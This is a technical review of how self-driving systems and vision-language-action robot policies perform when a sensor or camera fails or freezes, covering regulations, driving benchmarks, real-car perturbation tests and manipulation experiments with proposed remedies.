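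The co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said they rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. A safety case is the manufacturer's documented argument that the system is safe. Much of the work of showing that a car can recognise a frozen camera therefore falls to the manufacturer.

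China issued its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 automated driving systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and doesn't cover automated parking, as Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports. The online guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) says that the system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver, and that a Level 3 system must monitor whether its user can take over. China's industry ministry says the standard fully covers the core technical requirements of the UN's global technical regulation, according to the guide.

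According to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026), the February draft of the Chinese rules would require a Level 3 system to carry out a "minimal risk strategy" if the driver doesn't respond. This can include moving the car out of the way of traffic and stopping it.

Handing over and stopping both take time, and the car has to drive without the failed sensor until it stops. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h when its lidar fails silently. The detector needs ten consecutive alarms, the driver has 10 seconds to respond and doesn't, and the car then brakes at 4 m/s². A May 2026 proposal put the same deceleration into an annex of the draft UN technical regulation (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139*, 2026).

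| Stage | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ten consecutive alarms | 0.9 s | 25 m |
| Waiting for the driver | 10 s | 278 m |
| Braking to a stop | 6.9 s | 96 m |
| Total | 17.8 s | 399 m |

For the first 0.9 seconds the policy uses bad data, and for the next 17 seconds it has to steer and avoid obstacles with the remaining sensors. Slowing down as soon as the detector confirms the fault would shorten the distance travelled. But even a car that always stops after a sensor failure needs a policy that can drive without that sensor for several hundred metres.

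## Testing driving systems with a sensor lost

Engineers need to know whether a car can drive without a sensor before that sensor fails in traffic. They can replay recorded data with one sensor's stream removed. This is inexpensive and uses real readings, but the test is open-loop, so the driving system's actions don't affect the readings that follow. In a simulator they do, although the sensors, faults and traffic are only models of the real ones. Tests on a real car don't depend on such models, but they are slow and risky, so engineers run few of them. Fleets in daily service encounter faults that no engineer listed, but the operators hold most of the records.

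### Which sensor matters for what

In *Investigating the Effect of Sensor Modalities in Multi-Sensor Detection-Prediction Models*, Mohta, Chou and colleagues (2021) tested a model from Uber's self-driving unit on recorded city driving. The model detects road users and predicts where they will be three seconds later, using ten lidar sweeps, three radar sweeps and one image from the front camera. They trained versions without the camera, without the radar and without lidar intensity (the strength of each laser return). They couldn't remove the lidar points because the model needs the points' positions to combine the other inputs.

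The sensors helped with different outputs. Training without the camera lowered average precision (AP) for cyclists in the camera's view by 4.6 points and for pedestrians by 1.3, but hardly changed it for vehicles. Training without radar left vehicle detection unchanged but made the predicted positions of vehicles 1.3 cm worse, since radar helps estimate speed. Without intensity, the predicted positions of cyclists were 3.2 cm worse.

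The researchers then removed each stream from models that had trained with it.

| Lost stream and measure | All sensors | Trained without it | Loses it, ordinary training | Loses it, dropout training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera: cyclists in its view (AP) | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 74.8 |
| Radar: vehicles (AP) | 85.8 | 85.8 | 81.2 | 85.3 |
| Radar: vehicle position error | 36.0 cm | 37.3 cm | 41.3 cm | 37.7 cm |
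| Intensity: cyclists (AP) | 72.9 | 71.6 | 63.7 | 72.2 |

Losing the radar lowered vehicle detection by 4.6 points, but a model trained without radar detected vehicles as well as the full model. The whole loss therefore came from over-reliance on radar, and dropout training recovered nearly all of it. A model trained without a camera, by contrast, found no more cyclists than one that lost its camera, so the problem was missing information and there was almost nothing for dropout training to recover.

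Mohta and colleagues trained with sensor dropout, removing the camera and radar in 20% of examples each and lidar intensity in 10%. This lowered performance very little when all the sensors worked. A higher dropout rate for the camera improved results without the camera but lowered them with it. Setting the camera's features to zero worked better than giving the network a black image. However, the tests removed streams in the same way as the training did, so the results apply to flagged faults.

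*Bridging Past and Future* (2025) tested BridgeAD, a model that plans the car's own path, on recorded data. With only the front camera working, the planned path's average distance from the recorded one rose slightly, from 0.59 m to 0.68 m, but the collision rate of the plans more than doubled, from 0.09% to 0.22%. With blank images, the average distance was 2.76 m and the collision rate was 1.83%.

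Some sensor streams matter less than others. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026), camera–radar detectors were unaffected when 70% of the radar points were missing, and depth estimates got only slightly worse.

### What recorded data hide

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) found that DiffusionDrive, a model that drives from sensor data, had detected the other road user before 95.9% of its simulated collisions. A detection score therefore could not have predicted most of these crashes. No sensor was removed in these runs, and removing one would probably increase the share of undetected road users.

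Testing on recorded data can also hide a model's over-reliance on proprioception. *AutoE2E* (2026) describes a driving model's first runs in a closed-loop simulator. The model had no collisions in five scenes, but it left the road in four of them, 2.5 to 4.1 seconds after taking control. The researchers traced this to the model's record of how fast the car had recently been turning. In recorded data, a human's past turning is a good guide to what comes next. In closed loop, the model's own small errors entered that record, and the model copied them. When the researchers set the record to zero and replayed the data, the plan stayed within about 2° of straight, even where the live run had drifted by 5–10°. They had not yet repeated the closed-loop test with the record removed.

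### How VG-SAF weights damaged sensors

Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, ran one of the few closed-loop comparisons under both camera and lidar faults. Their method, VG-SAF, tries to ignore the damaged part of a sensor's data and keep the rest. It works as follows:

1. During training, a fault generator applies one of eight camera faults, such as mud on the lens or motion blur, or one of five lidar faults, such as a blocked sector. It also produces a damage mask, which gives each position a value M from 0 (untouched) to 1 (destroyed).
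2. One network processes the camera image and another processes a top-down lidar grid. Each estimates an uncertainty V for every position. The training target for damaged data is V on the clean data multiplied by exp(αM). With α = 3, V should be about 4.5 times as high where the data are half destroyed and 20 times as high where they are fully destroyed.
3. A local gate multiplies the features in each cell by exp(−ηV), where training sets η. If η were 0.2, a cell with V = 1 would keep 82% of its strength and a cell with V = 10 would keep 14%.
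4. A trust weight divides influence between the two sensors. For each sensor, the method takes the 25th percentile of V, so a sensor that still has many clean cells keeps its trust. A softmax turns the two values into shares t that add up to 1, with more for the less uncertain sensor. The weight is 0.15 + 0.7t, so it never falls below 0.15.
5. The method multiplies the gated features by the trust weights, averages each sensor's features over its grid and joins the results. A recurrent network then outputs four future positions for the car.

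Suppose the lidar's 25th percentile rises to 20 while the camera's stays at 1. If training has set the softmax's scaling factor to 0.1 for both, the shares are 0.87 for the camera and 0.13 for the lidar, and the trust weights are 0.76 and 0.24.

RAF, the camera gate tested in real fog and snow, took its reliability targets from lidar and radar. The damage mask provides targets for training both camera and lidar gates, but those targets are only as realistic as the simulated faults.

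### The driving scores

*TransFuser* (2022), a paper on the driving network of that name, introduced Longest6, the benchmark that Tao and colleagues used. Longest6 consists of the six longest routes in each of six towns in the CARLA driving simulator, 36 routes in all, averaging 1.5 km. Traffic is as dense as the simulator allows, and each route has its own combination of weather and daylight.

The main metric is the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. The penalty is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes 90% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 90 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 37.8.

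Tao and colleagues drove every route three times under each condition. They compared VG-SAF with TransFuser, which uses attention to combine camera and lidar features at several stages, and with a network that gives both sensors fixed, equal weights.

| Damaged sensor | Equal weights | TransFuser | VG-SAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14.7 ± 5.8 | 32.1 ± 7.3 | 42.6 ± 5.9 |
| Lidar | 16.2 ± 6.0 | 36.4 ± 6.8 | 44.9 ± 5.4 |
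| Both | 10.8 ± 5.2 | 24.5 ± 7.0 | 38.2 ± 6.1 |

VG-SAF did best in all three conditions, and its lead over TransFuser was largest when both sensors were damaged. The ± figures are standard deviations between runs, and they are large. With three runs each, the 10.5-point lead under camera damage is only about twice its standard error. VG-SAF's lead across all three conditions is better evidence than its lead in any one of them.

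The paper's main weakness is that it gives no driving score with clean sensors. VG-SAF's retention under camera damage would be 0.89 if its clean score were 48, but 0.66 if it were 65. Part of its lead over TransFuser could come from driving better even with clean sensors. The 2022 paper gives TransFuser a clean score of 47.3, but that result used three networks combined and different training data, so it can't replace the missing score.

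The single-sensor comparisons don't help much either. Tao and colleagues tested a camera-only system with a damaged camera (18.4) and a lidar-only system with a damaged lidar (16.8), so neither had a working sensor. Judging whether fusion copes well with a damaged camera would require comparing it with a lidar-only system whose lidar works.

The test faults also came from the same catalogue as the training faults, though they were newly drawn at random and some were more severe. Tao and colleagues matched the networks' feature extractors and driving data but describe fault training only for VG-SAF, so that training may explain some of the gain. For the car detector BEVFusion, training on faults accounted for more of the improvement than the design did. Tao and colleagues didn't run four rival methods built for bad weather or damaged sensors, because a fair comparison would have required matching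 each method's training and test set-up.

A further test used random and oval patches of damage that didn't copy any training fault. With about half of both inputs damaged, the typical error in the planned positions was about 1.3 m with the gate and trust weight switched off, 0.4 m with the trust weight alone and 0.3 m with both. This is encouraging for unfamiliar faults, but the test was open-loop. Switching off the gate and trust weight also gives the later layers features unlike those in training, which probably exaggerates the benefit.

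### Total loss is outside VG-SAF's strengths

The catalogue includes camera blackouts but no frozen images. Its most severe lidar fault fills the scan with false returns, so it doesn't represent a lidar that sends nothing. Each fault lasted for the whole route, so the tests didn't measure what happens at the moment a sensor fails in traffic.

Tao and colleagues acknowledge that when a stream is completely destroyed, the local gate can no longer pick out reliable cells. They suggest adding a separate sensor-health signal or a fallback policy. Their measurements show that the trust weight may not be enough. When the lidar was completely destroyed, its trust share fell by 0.47. When the camera was completely destroyed, its trust share fell by only 0.11, even though its estimated uncertainty rose to 37.5 times the normal level.

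The combined effect of the gate and the trust weight is just as uneven. At 90% damage, the lidar's average weight fell from 0.25 to 0.01, while the camera's fell only from 0.50 to 0.38, still above the 0.34 given to an undamaged lidar. These weights don't measure influence exactly, because the two sensors' features can differ in size, but they are a reason to test a blackout separately before relying on this method.

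### Driving without lidar or radar

In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) measured how much each sensor contributes to closed-loop driving by training separate versions of TransFuser v6 for different sensor sets. Routes in the Longest6 v2 benchmark are about 2 km long, while those in Bench2Drive are about 150 m. Each driving score is an average over three trained models.

| Sensors | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
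|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 43 ± 1 | 91.6 ± 0.7 |
| Cameras and lidar | 52 ± 7 | 94.7 ± 0.6 |
| Cameras and radar | 52 ± 1 | 94.2 ± 0.7 |
| Cameras, lidar and radar | 54 ± 5 | 95.0 ± 0.7 |

Removing lidar or radar alone lowered the score on the long routes by 2 points, which is well within the variation between models, but removing both lowered it by 11. Tests that removed only one sensor at a time would have made both look unnecessary. The short routes also show little of the difference, because a car has less time to run into problems on them.

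These models never lost a sensor while driving, so their results show only what the remaining sensors can support. A model that loses its lidar partway through a drive could do much worse. The radar result also depends on the simulator. *SpaRC-AD* (2025), which tested a driving model with cameras and radar on Bench2Drive, warns that CARLA's simplified radar doesn't reproduce the complex behaviour of real radar signals.

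Lacking a view in some direction is a different problem from lacking a kind of sensor. *SteerVLA* (2026) attributes some of its model's failures in simulation to having only a front camera, which can't show an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. Changing the fusion step would not fix this, because the model has no input that covers the area behind the car.

Heavy noise can be dangerous even when every sensor still sends data. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that TransFuser++, another version of TransFuser, had collisions on seven of ten Bench2Drive routes under severe image noise. Adapting the model to the noise during the test reduced this to four. The size of that gain is uncertain because the test used only ten routes and the best-scoring configuration was chosen for the report.

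*Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) simulates a race car that loses sensors partway through a run. The car starts at 270 km/h, 100 m behind an opponent travelling at 220 km/h. As it begins to overtake, it loses all GPS and optical sensor measurements, and its motion sensors and lidar-based position estimate lag by 100 milliseconds. The car wobbles slightly, completes the overtake and stops safely. This is one example on an oval track, and it mainly tests whether the car can keep track of its own position.

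### Faults on a real car

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, altered the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat as it drove at 20 km/h on a public street. The 450 m street had three curves, no lane markings and parked cars partly blocking the lane. The researchers tested two separate systems. One uses a neural network to steer from a front camera image, and the other finds obstacles by grouping lidar points that are close together, then plans a path around them.

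The researchers collected 72 perturbations, including weather, noise, blur and missing data, and first measured their effects on recordings. Some were too slow for live use, such as a simulated snowfall that took about 36 seconds per lidar scan. On the road, they began with the highest severity and reduced it after each failure. The table shows some of the mismatches between the results on recordings and on the road.

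| Perturbation | On recorded data | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: raindrops | Mean squared steering error of 0.80 | Finished at the highest severity |
| Camera: high-pass filter | Mean squared steering error of 0.10 | Collided after 96% of the route at the highest severity |
| Lidar: points thinned at random | Kept 74% of detections | Finished at the highest severity |
| Lidar: fewer beams | Kept 75% of detections | Collided at two of three severities |
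| Lidar: impulse noise | Kept 96% of detections | Failed at all three severities |

The pattern of missing lidar points matters. The two ways of thinning the data removed almost the same share of detections from the recordings, but only the loss of beams caused crashes.

The two systems also failed differently. Camera faults caused wild steering at the start, turns that were too wide or too sharp, and collisions. When the researchers cut out part of the camera image, the car failed at the three highest of five severities. Lidar faults mostly caused collisions with obstacles. During successful lidar runs, the system still detected vehicles within 5 m at least 94% of the time on average, but it briefly lost some vehicles before detecting them again. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that this kept the planner from producing a stable path, and that even a short gap in detection could cause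 a crash.

In the camera tests, steering error on recordings correlated with the failure rate on the road at 0.56, but none of the five worst cases on recordings was among the five worst on the road. For lidar, lost detections correlated with failures at 0.40, and two of the five worst cases were the same in both. An engineer who used recordings to choose which faults to try on the road would therefore miss some of the most dangerous ones.

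The strongest result came from retraining the camera network with an altered copy of each training image. The researchers tested both versions on drives with real mud on the windscreen, raindrops, glare and a wet road. The original network completed one run, while the retrained network completed all 12. The retrained network also drove slightly more accurately in normal conditions. The altered images didn't need to look much like the real faults to help.

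However, the training and test drives were on the same street, in different seasons. Neither system combined a camera with lidar, so these tests can't show whether one sensor would have made up for the other. The tests also didn't include a complete blackout or a frozen stream.

### Waymo, Tesla and evidence from fleets

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has described a car that drove itself back to its depot with a branch blocking one of its cameras. This is a useful example of a real fault and a sensible response, but it is a company anecdote about one trip and doesn't establish how often other cars with a blocked camera stopped, needed help or made a mistake.

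Waymo's cars carry cameras, lidar and radar. The company says it uses all three because they fail for different reasons, so one can cover for another. For example, low sun can blind a camera but not a radar.

Tesla relies on cameras, and in 2021 it began leaving radar out of new cars. Elon Musk, its chief executive, has argued that if radar or lidar readings conflict with the cameras, the car has to choose which to use, and that this ambiguity adds risk. On this view, developers do better to train a system well on one kind of sensor than to reconcile several kinds. Cameras with overlapping views can still provide a backup if mud covers one lens.

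The problem Tesla raised is real. In the 2022 TransFuser tests, a network that added camera and lidar features scored 22.5, below the 37.3 of a version with no lidar. But TransFuser scored 47.3 with the same two sensors, so the harm came from how the network combined them. Removing lidar also ends the disagreement between sensors without correcting the cameras' errors. If glare hides a lorry from every forward camera, a camera-only car still misses it and has no second measurement to reveal the mistake.

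In *LEAD*, adding lidar and radar raised the score on long routes from 43 to 54, which supports Waymo's approach. But the tests used a simulator with idealised sensors, and the benefit would shrink if fog degraded the cameras and lidar together. A car with several kinds of sensor also needs training that prevents over-reliance on any one of them, or it may lose the benefit when a sensor fails.

The two companies' crash rates can't settle the dispute, because their cars differ in software, maps, driving areas and the role of a human driver as well as in sensors. In October 2024, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's driving software after crashes in glare, fog and dust. Those crashes are a reason to examine camera-only driving in poor visibility, but calculating a crash rate would also require the number of miles driven safely in similar conditions.

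Fleet crash totals would also hide the effect of rare faults. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles, has one crash per million miles and has a blocked camera for one mile in every 10,000. The camera would be blocked for 10,000 miles in total, which would produce 0.01 crashes at the normal rate. Even if the blockage made crashes 20 times as likely, it would add only about 0.2 crashes to a total of 100.

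Operators could provide better evidence by publishing logs of each sensor fault, including its duration, the weather, the car's response and any hard braking or human intervention. They would also need to publish the miles driven in each condition, with and without the fault. To isolate the value of lidar and radar, a company could train a camera-only policy and a multi-sensor policy on the same drives, then test both in the same cars with safety drivers. Withholding one sensor's data during some of those tests would show whether the extra sensors still help when one fails.

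## Testing robot manipulation with a camera lost

A robot arm that loses a camera may fail to finish its task. It may also knock over other objects, drop what it is holding or press hard against the table. Most tests record only whether the arm finished the task, so they miss these outcomes.

A VLA that controls an arm usually receives images from two cameras. The scene camera views the table and the arm from a fixed position. The wrist camera moves with the hand and shows the gripper and whatever is near it. Many VLAs also receive proprioception. In Suh and colleagues' simulations, this was eight numbers giving the position and orientation of the hand and the positions of its two fingers.

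Suh and colleagues tested two VLAs, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T, on the LIBERO tasks. The simulated arm carries out 20 actions per second. π0.5 predicts ten actions at a time and executes five before using new images, while GR00T predicts 40 and executes eight. A camera fault can therefore take up to 0.25 seconds to affect π0.5's actions and up to 0.4 seconds to affect GR00T's.

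### Success under blackouts and freezes

The researchers blacked out or froze one camera's image, either from the start of the task or shortly after the gripper closed. The faults were silent and lasted until the end of the run. They also trained a version of each VLA without proprioception. The table shows success rates for faults present from the start, with 450 runs per condition.

| Policy | No fault | Scene blackout | Wrist blackout | Scene freeze | Wrist freeze |
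|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 93.1% | 28.9% | 13.1% | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| π0.5, no proprioception | 94.4% | 9.1% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GR00T | 98.7% | 51.6% | 12.2% | 9.3% | 0.0% |
| GR00T, no proprioception | 97.1% | 34.4% | 0.0% | 5.1% | 0.0% |

Losing the wrist camera hurt performance more than losing the scene camera, and replacing the missing image with an old one hurt more than replacing it with a black one. The order changes when the fault begins after the gripper has closed. The results cover only LIBERO's Spatial tasks, with 150 runs per condition and proprioception available.

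| Policy and onset | Scene blackout | Wrist blackout | Scene freeze | Wrist freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, from the start | 23.3% | 21.3% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| π0.5, after the gripper closes | 66.0% | 77.3% | 6.7% | 69.3% |
| GR00T, from the start | 44.7% | 8.0% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| GR00T, after the gripper closes | 72.7% | 58.0% | 9.3% | 26.0% |

A later fault leaves less of the task to do, which explains some of the improvement. But a frozen scene camera remained almost as harmful as before. This may be because a wrist image taken just after a grasp shows the object between the fingers, which stays true while the arm carries it. A scene image from the same moment shows the arm at the pick-up point, which is wrong as soon as the arm moves.

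### How a frozen image leads to wrong commands

A frozen image is still correct at first, so the policy's next commands are normal. Suppose the wrist image freezes with the hand 10 cm above a bowl, and the policy lowers the hand by 1 cm per step. Ten steps later, the hand has reached the bowl. With a working camera, the policy would now close the gripper and lift, but the frozen image still shows a 10 cm gap, so the policy keeps commanding the hand to move down.

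This fits the drift in commands that Suh and colleagues recorded when the wrist camera's image froze. By steps 50 to 79, the direction of π0.5's commands under a freeze was unrelated to their normal direction, while under a wrist blackout the median cosine similarity to normal commands was still 0.74. Blackouts disturbed the gripper more, making the policies switch repeatedly between opening and closing it.

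### The harm that success rates hide

To measure harm, the researchers recorded several physical outcomes in the Spatial runs. A run counted as having a displaced object if an object other than the target stayed more than 2 cm from where it began, and as having sustained force if the contact force exceeded 100 newtons, roughly the weight of 10 kg, for at least five steps in a row. The table shows the share of π0.5's runs with each outcome when the fault was present from the start.

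| Outcome | No fault | Scene blackout | Scene freeze | Wrist blackout | Wrist freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 95.3% | 23.3% | 2.7% | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| Another object displaced | 2.0% | 14.0% | 39.3% | 5.3% | 42.7% |
| Sustained force | 0.0% | 1.3% | 36.7% | 0.0% | 36.0% |
| A joint exceeds its speed limit | 0.0% | 0.0% | 85.3% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

The policy failed most of the time under both wrist-camera faults, but it displaced objects in eight times as many runs under a freeze as under a blackout. The freeze also raised the share of steps spent touching something other than the target from 1.4% to 19.5%. GR00T exceeded a joint speed limit in 3.3% of runs under a wrist blackout and 82.0% under a wrist freeze.

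The size of the commands doesn't explain the difference between the wrist faults. π0.5's average movement command was slightly smaller under the freeze (0.65) than under the blackout (0.67), so the direction of the commands probably mattered more. Comparisons with fault-free runs are less fair, because a successful run ends early and gives the arm less time to hit anything.

Drops followed a different pattern. When the wrist-camera fault began after the gripper closed, GR00T without proprioception dropped the object in 42.7% of runs under a blackout and 6.7% under a freeze. For π0.5 without proprioception, the rates were 28.7% and 6.7%. With proprioception, drops were too rare to say which fault was worse. π0.5, for example, dropped the object in six of 150 runs under a blackout and three of 150 under a freeze.

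### The same faults on real robots

Suh and colleagues also trained π0.5 to put a block in a bowl with a real WidowX arm, and ran ten trials per condition. With proprioception, the model succeeded in all 10 trials when both cameras worked, 9 with the scene camera black, 5 with it frozen, and none with the wrist camera black or frozen. In two of the nine successes with the scene camera black, the arm touched something it shouldn't have. Freezing a camera sharply increased the number of runs near a joint limit in simulation, but did not do so consistently on the real arm.

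The 9 out of 10 successes may not carry over to other robots. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), a benchmark of visual faults, includes trials on a Franka arm in which π0.5 also received a black scene image. π0.5 succeeded in 0 of 10 trials at picking up and placing an object and 1 of 10 at moving one, compared with 10 of 10 at each task with working cameras. Proprioception might explain part of the difference, since the WidowX policy without it failed all ten trials under scene blackout. The tasks and training data also differed.

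The benchmark's simulated tests compare three VLAs with three world-action models, which learn to predict how the scene will change as well as which action to take. The success rates below are averaged over several ways of removing a view or making it out of date.

| Model | No fault | Scene view missing | Wrist view missing | Scene view old | Wrist view old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (VLA) | 97.0% | 43.2% | 15.3% | 37.2% | 10.9% |
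| π0 (VLA) | 92.5% | 48.8% | 7.6% | 32.9% | 21.2% |
| π0.5 (VLA) | 97.2% | 43.3% | 2.2% | 21.4% | 19.7% |
| FastWAM (world-action) | 98.8% | 19.7% | 0.6% | 21.7% | 12.4% |
| LingBot-VA (world-action) | 97.0% | 40.6% | 1.4% | 55.8% | 13.3% |
| LaWAM (world-action) | 98.5% | 0.9% | 35.0% | 10.0% | 23.3% |

Five of the six models depend more on the wrist camera, but LaWAM depends more on the scene camera. So an engineer has to test each model instead of assuming the wrist camera matters most.

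Even a slightly old image can make a robot fail. On the Franka, delaying the scene camera by one replanning cycle cut π0.5's pick-and-place success from 10 out of 10 to 2 out of 10, but didn't affect its success at the shorter moving task.

In *LIBERO-VPro*, π0.5 still succeeded in 93.4% of runs when the software hid some or all of the target object, but in only 22.3% when another object stood in the target's usual place. The models had apparently learned where objects tend to be, so a policy that succeeds on LIBERO with a camera missing may be relying on a familiar layout and could do worse in a kitchen where people move things.

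### What proprioception can replace

In Suh and colleagues' main test, proprioception raised success under scene blackout by about 20 points for π0.5 and 17 for GR00T, but it helped much less with frozen images. To find out what proprioception was replacing, the researchers hid parts of the scene from one camera without changing the simulated physics. The table shows success rates on the Spatial tasks.

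| Hidden from one camera | π0.5 | π0.5, no proprioception | GR00T | GR00T, no proprioception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene camera: arm and palm | 63.3% | 18.7% | 74.0% | 44.0% |
| Scene camera: objects | 42.0% | 36.0% | 82.7% | 57.3% |
| Wrist camera: fingers | 59.3% | 25.3% | 88.0% | 12.7% |
| Wrist camera: objects | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Proprioception can largely make up for not seeing the robot's own body, because it also measures the body's position. It can't locate objects, and having it made no difference when objects disappeared from the wrist view.

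Hiding only the objects from the wrist camera hurt performance more than blacking out its whole image. With the whole image blacked out, π0.5 scored 21.3% and GR00T scored 8.0% on the same tasks. Hiding only the objects leaves a picture of a gripper above an empty table, which is false evidence that nothing is there. Some car detectors similarly did worse with a damaged lidar than with no lidar.

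Proprioception can reduce harm without improving success. When the wrist camera was blacked out on the WidowX, π0.5 failed every trial with or without proprioception, but the arm's smallest distance to a joint limit was typically 0.167 radians with it and 0.007 without it. But in simulation, when the wrist camera's image was frozen, π0.5 displaced objects in slightly more runs with proprioception (42.7%) than without it (37.3%).

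Other research gives reasons to remove proprioception. *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (2026) finds that proprioception reduces training error faster than images do, which suppresses visual learning. The effect appears in phases when the robot changes its motion and needs to locate a target. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) removes proprioception and relies on two wide-angle wrist cameras. On real robots, average success rose from 0% to 85% in tests at new heights and from 6% to 64% at new horizontal positions.

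These findings are compatible with those of Suh and colleagues, who broke a camera in familiar layouts, whereas the 2025 tests changed the layout while the cameras worked. A policy that has memorised a path through joint positions would fail the layout tests but could still do well with a camera off, so some of proprioception's apparent value on LIBERO may be memorised movement. Testing camera loss with objects in new places would separate the effect of memorised movement from any other benefit of proprioception.

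A designer can keep proprioception but limit its influence on training. The 2026 paper does this by reducing proprioception's gradient during the phases in which it dominates. According to *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (2026), measuring the robot's state relative to the start of each run, instead of in absolute coordinates, can also make policies more reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

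### Training with black images

Suh and colleagues next trained π0.5 with one camera's image blacked out in 20% of examples. In another version, they blacked out each camera's image in 10% of examples, but never both at once. The table shows success rates on the Spatial tasks, with proprioception.

| Training | No fault | Scene blackout | Scene freeze | Wrist blackout | Wrist freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
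| Ordinary | 93.3% | 22.0% | 2.7% | 20.7% | 0.0% |
| Scene camera black | 94.7% | 94.0% | 53.0% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Wrist camera black | 93.3% | 16.7% | 0.0% | 73.3% | 30.0% |
| Either camera black | 94.3% | 85.7% | 12.7% | 68.3% | 8.7% |

Training on blackouts almost eliminated the damage from scene blackouts and did not reduce performance when both cameras worked. Ordinary GR00T fell from 99.3% to 8.0% under a wrist blackout, but reached 93.3% after training with the wrist camera black. The other inputs were therefore enough for at least 93.3%, so at least 85 of the 91 lost points came from the policy's learned over-reliance on the wrist camera.

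The partial protection against freezes is of limited use because it was strongest when training removed only one particular camera and mostly disappeared when training could remove either. This is perhaps because a policy trained to expect scene blackouts learns to ignore the scene camera, so a frozen image from it can do little harm, while a policy trained to lose either camera has to keep using both. The 30% success under wrist freeze also depended on the model and inputs. GR00T stayed at 0% on the same tasks, as did π0.5 without proprioception.

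Training directly on old images worked poorly in the researchers' short training runs. Applied to a π0.5 model already trained on LIBERO, it raised success under scene freeze from 0% to 7.3% and left success under wrist freeze at 0%.

Training on blackouts had mixed effects on harm. With proprioception, training on scene blackouts cut the share of runs with displaced objects under scene freeze from 25.3% to 6.0%. Without proprioception, training on wrist blackouts reduced excessive joint speeds under wrist freeze but raised unintended contact from 5.9% to 10.0% of steps. These figures cover only the first 105 steps of each run, so they aren't comparable with the earlier harm measures.

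The trained policies gave more attention to the working camera, so the researchers gave an ordinary policy the same attention shares. Its success under scene blackout rose only from 22.0% to 26.7%. This is another reason to doubt that attention shares measure how much a policy depends on each stream. Targeted Modality Dropout used these shares to choose which streams to remove on a real two-armed robot.

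### Replacing the image with an average

Suh and colleagues' other remedy doesn't require training the policy. It averages each image token over many normal images, then replaces an image's tokens with these averages whenever the image is completely black or identical to the one before. The table shows π0.5's success rates with and without the replacement.

| Fault | From the start, unchanged | From the start, replaced | At the grasp, unchanged | At the grasp, replaced |
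|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene blackout | 22.7% | 64.7% | 60.7% | 76.7% |
| Scene freeze | 6.0% | 68.0% | 7.3% | 76.7% |
| Wrist blackout | 23.3% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 50.7% |
| Wrist freeze | 0.0% | 26.0% | 68.7% | 47.3% |

Replacing a scene image helped throughout, but replacing a wrist image at the grasp lowered success by more than 20 points. The replacement is an average over every phase of the task, so it probably misrepresents a hand that has just picked something up. For GR00T, replacement helped when the scene camera froze but hurt when it went black.

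When the fault was present from the start of a run, replacing the faulty image with an average one led to less contact and fewer displaced objects if the camera had frozen. If the scene camera had gone black, replacement raised π0.5's success rate to 64.7%, but it also raised the share of runs with displaced objects from 6.7% to 13.3%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a black image makes the arm move less, whereas the policy may treat the average image as a real view and act on it.

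### Losing a camera partway through a task

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act Under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested flagged faults. Their benchmark, MAIL-Bench, covers 18 kitchen tasks in 900 simulated scenes. It works as follows:

1. The policy attempts each scene with every camera working. If it fails, the benchmark excludes that scene from the fault tests.
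2. If it succeeds, the simulator resets the scene and runs the policy again with the same random seed.
3. At 30%, 45% or 60% of the policy's own completion time, the software removes the wrist camera, both third-person cameras or all three. They stay off for the rest of the run.
4. The software discards any actions left in the current chunk and asks the policy for new ones, with the missing cameras marked as unavailable.

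The score for each fault is the share of the originally solved scenes that the policy still solves, averaged over the tasks. This measures retention, so a policy can't score well simply by performing better without faults.

Jiang and colleagues also propose a remedy called MINT. In training, 60% of examples have every camera, 17% lack the wrist camera, 17% lack the third-person cameras and 6% have no cameras at all. Most camera losses start partway through a demonstration and last until its end, and the rest come in short bursts. The network skips the missing cameras' tokens.

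When a camera fails in use, MINT can also supply an estimate of its view. For third-person cameras, it uses a world model that predicts new images from the robot's actions. The model also predicts the wrist view, which the software compares with the real wrist image. If the two differ too much, or after 64 steps (3.2 seconds), the software permanently withdraws the estimate and marks the third-person view as missing. MINT keeps choosing actions from the sensors that still work, whereas the retrieval method replays a stored demonstration.

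When the wrist camera is lost, MINT estimates how the pixels moved between the last two images and continues that motion. It starts checking this estimate only after 64 steps, which is a long time to use an unverified picture, given that commands based on a frozen wrist image had gone badly wrong within 2.5 to 4 seconds.

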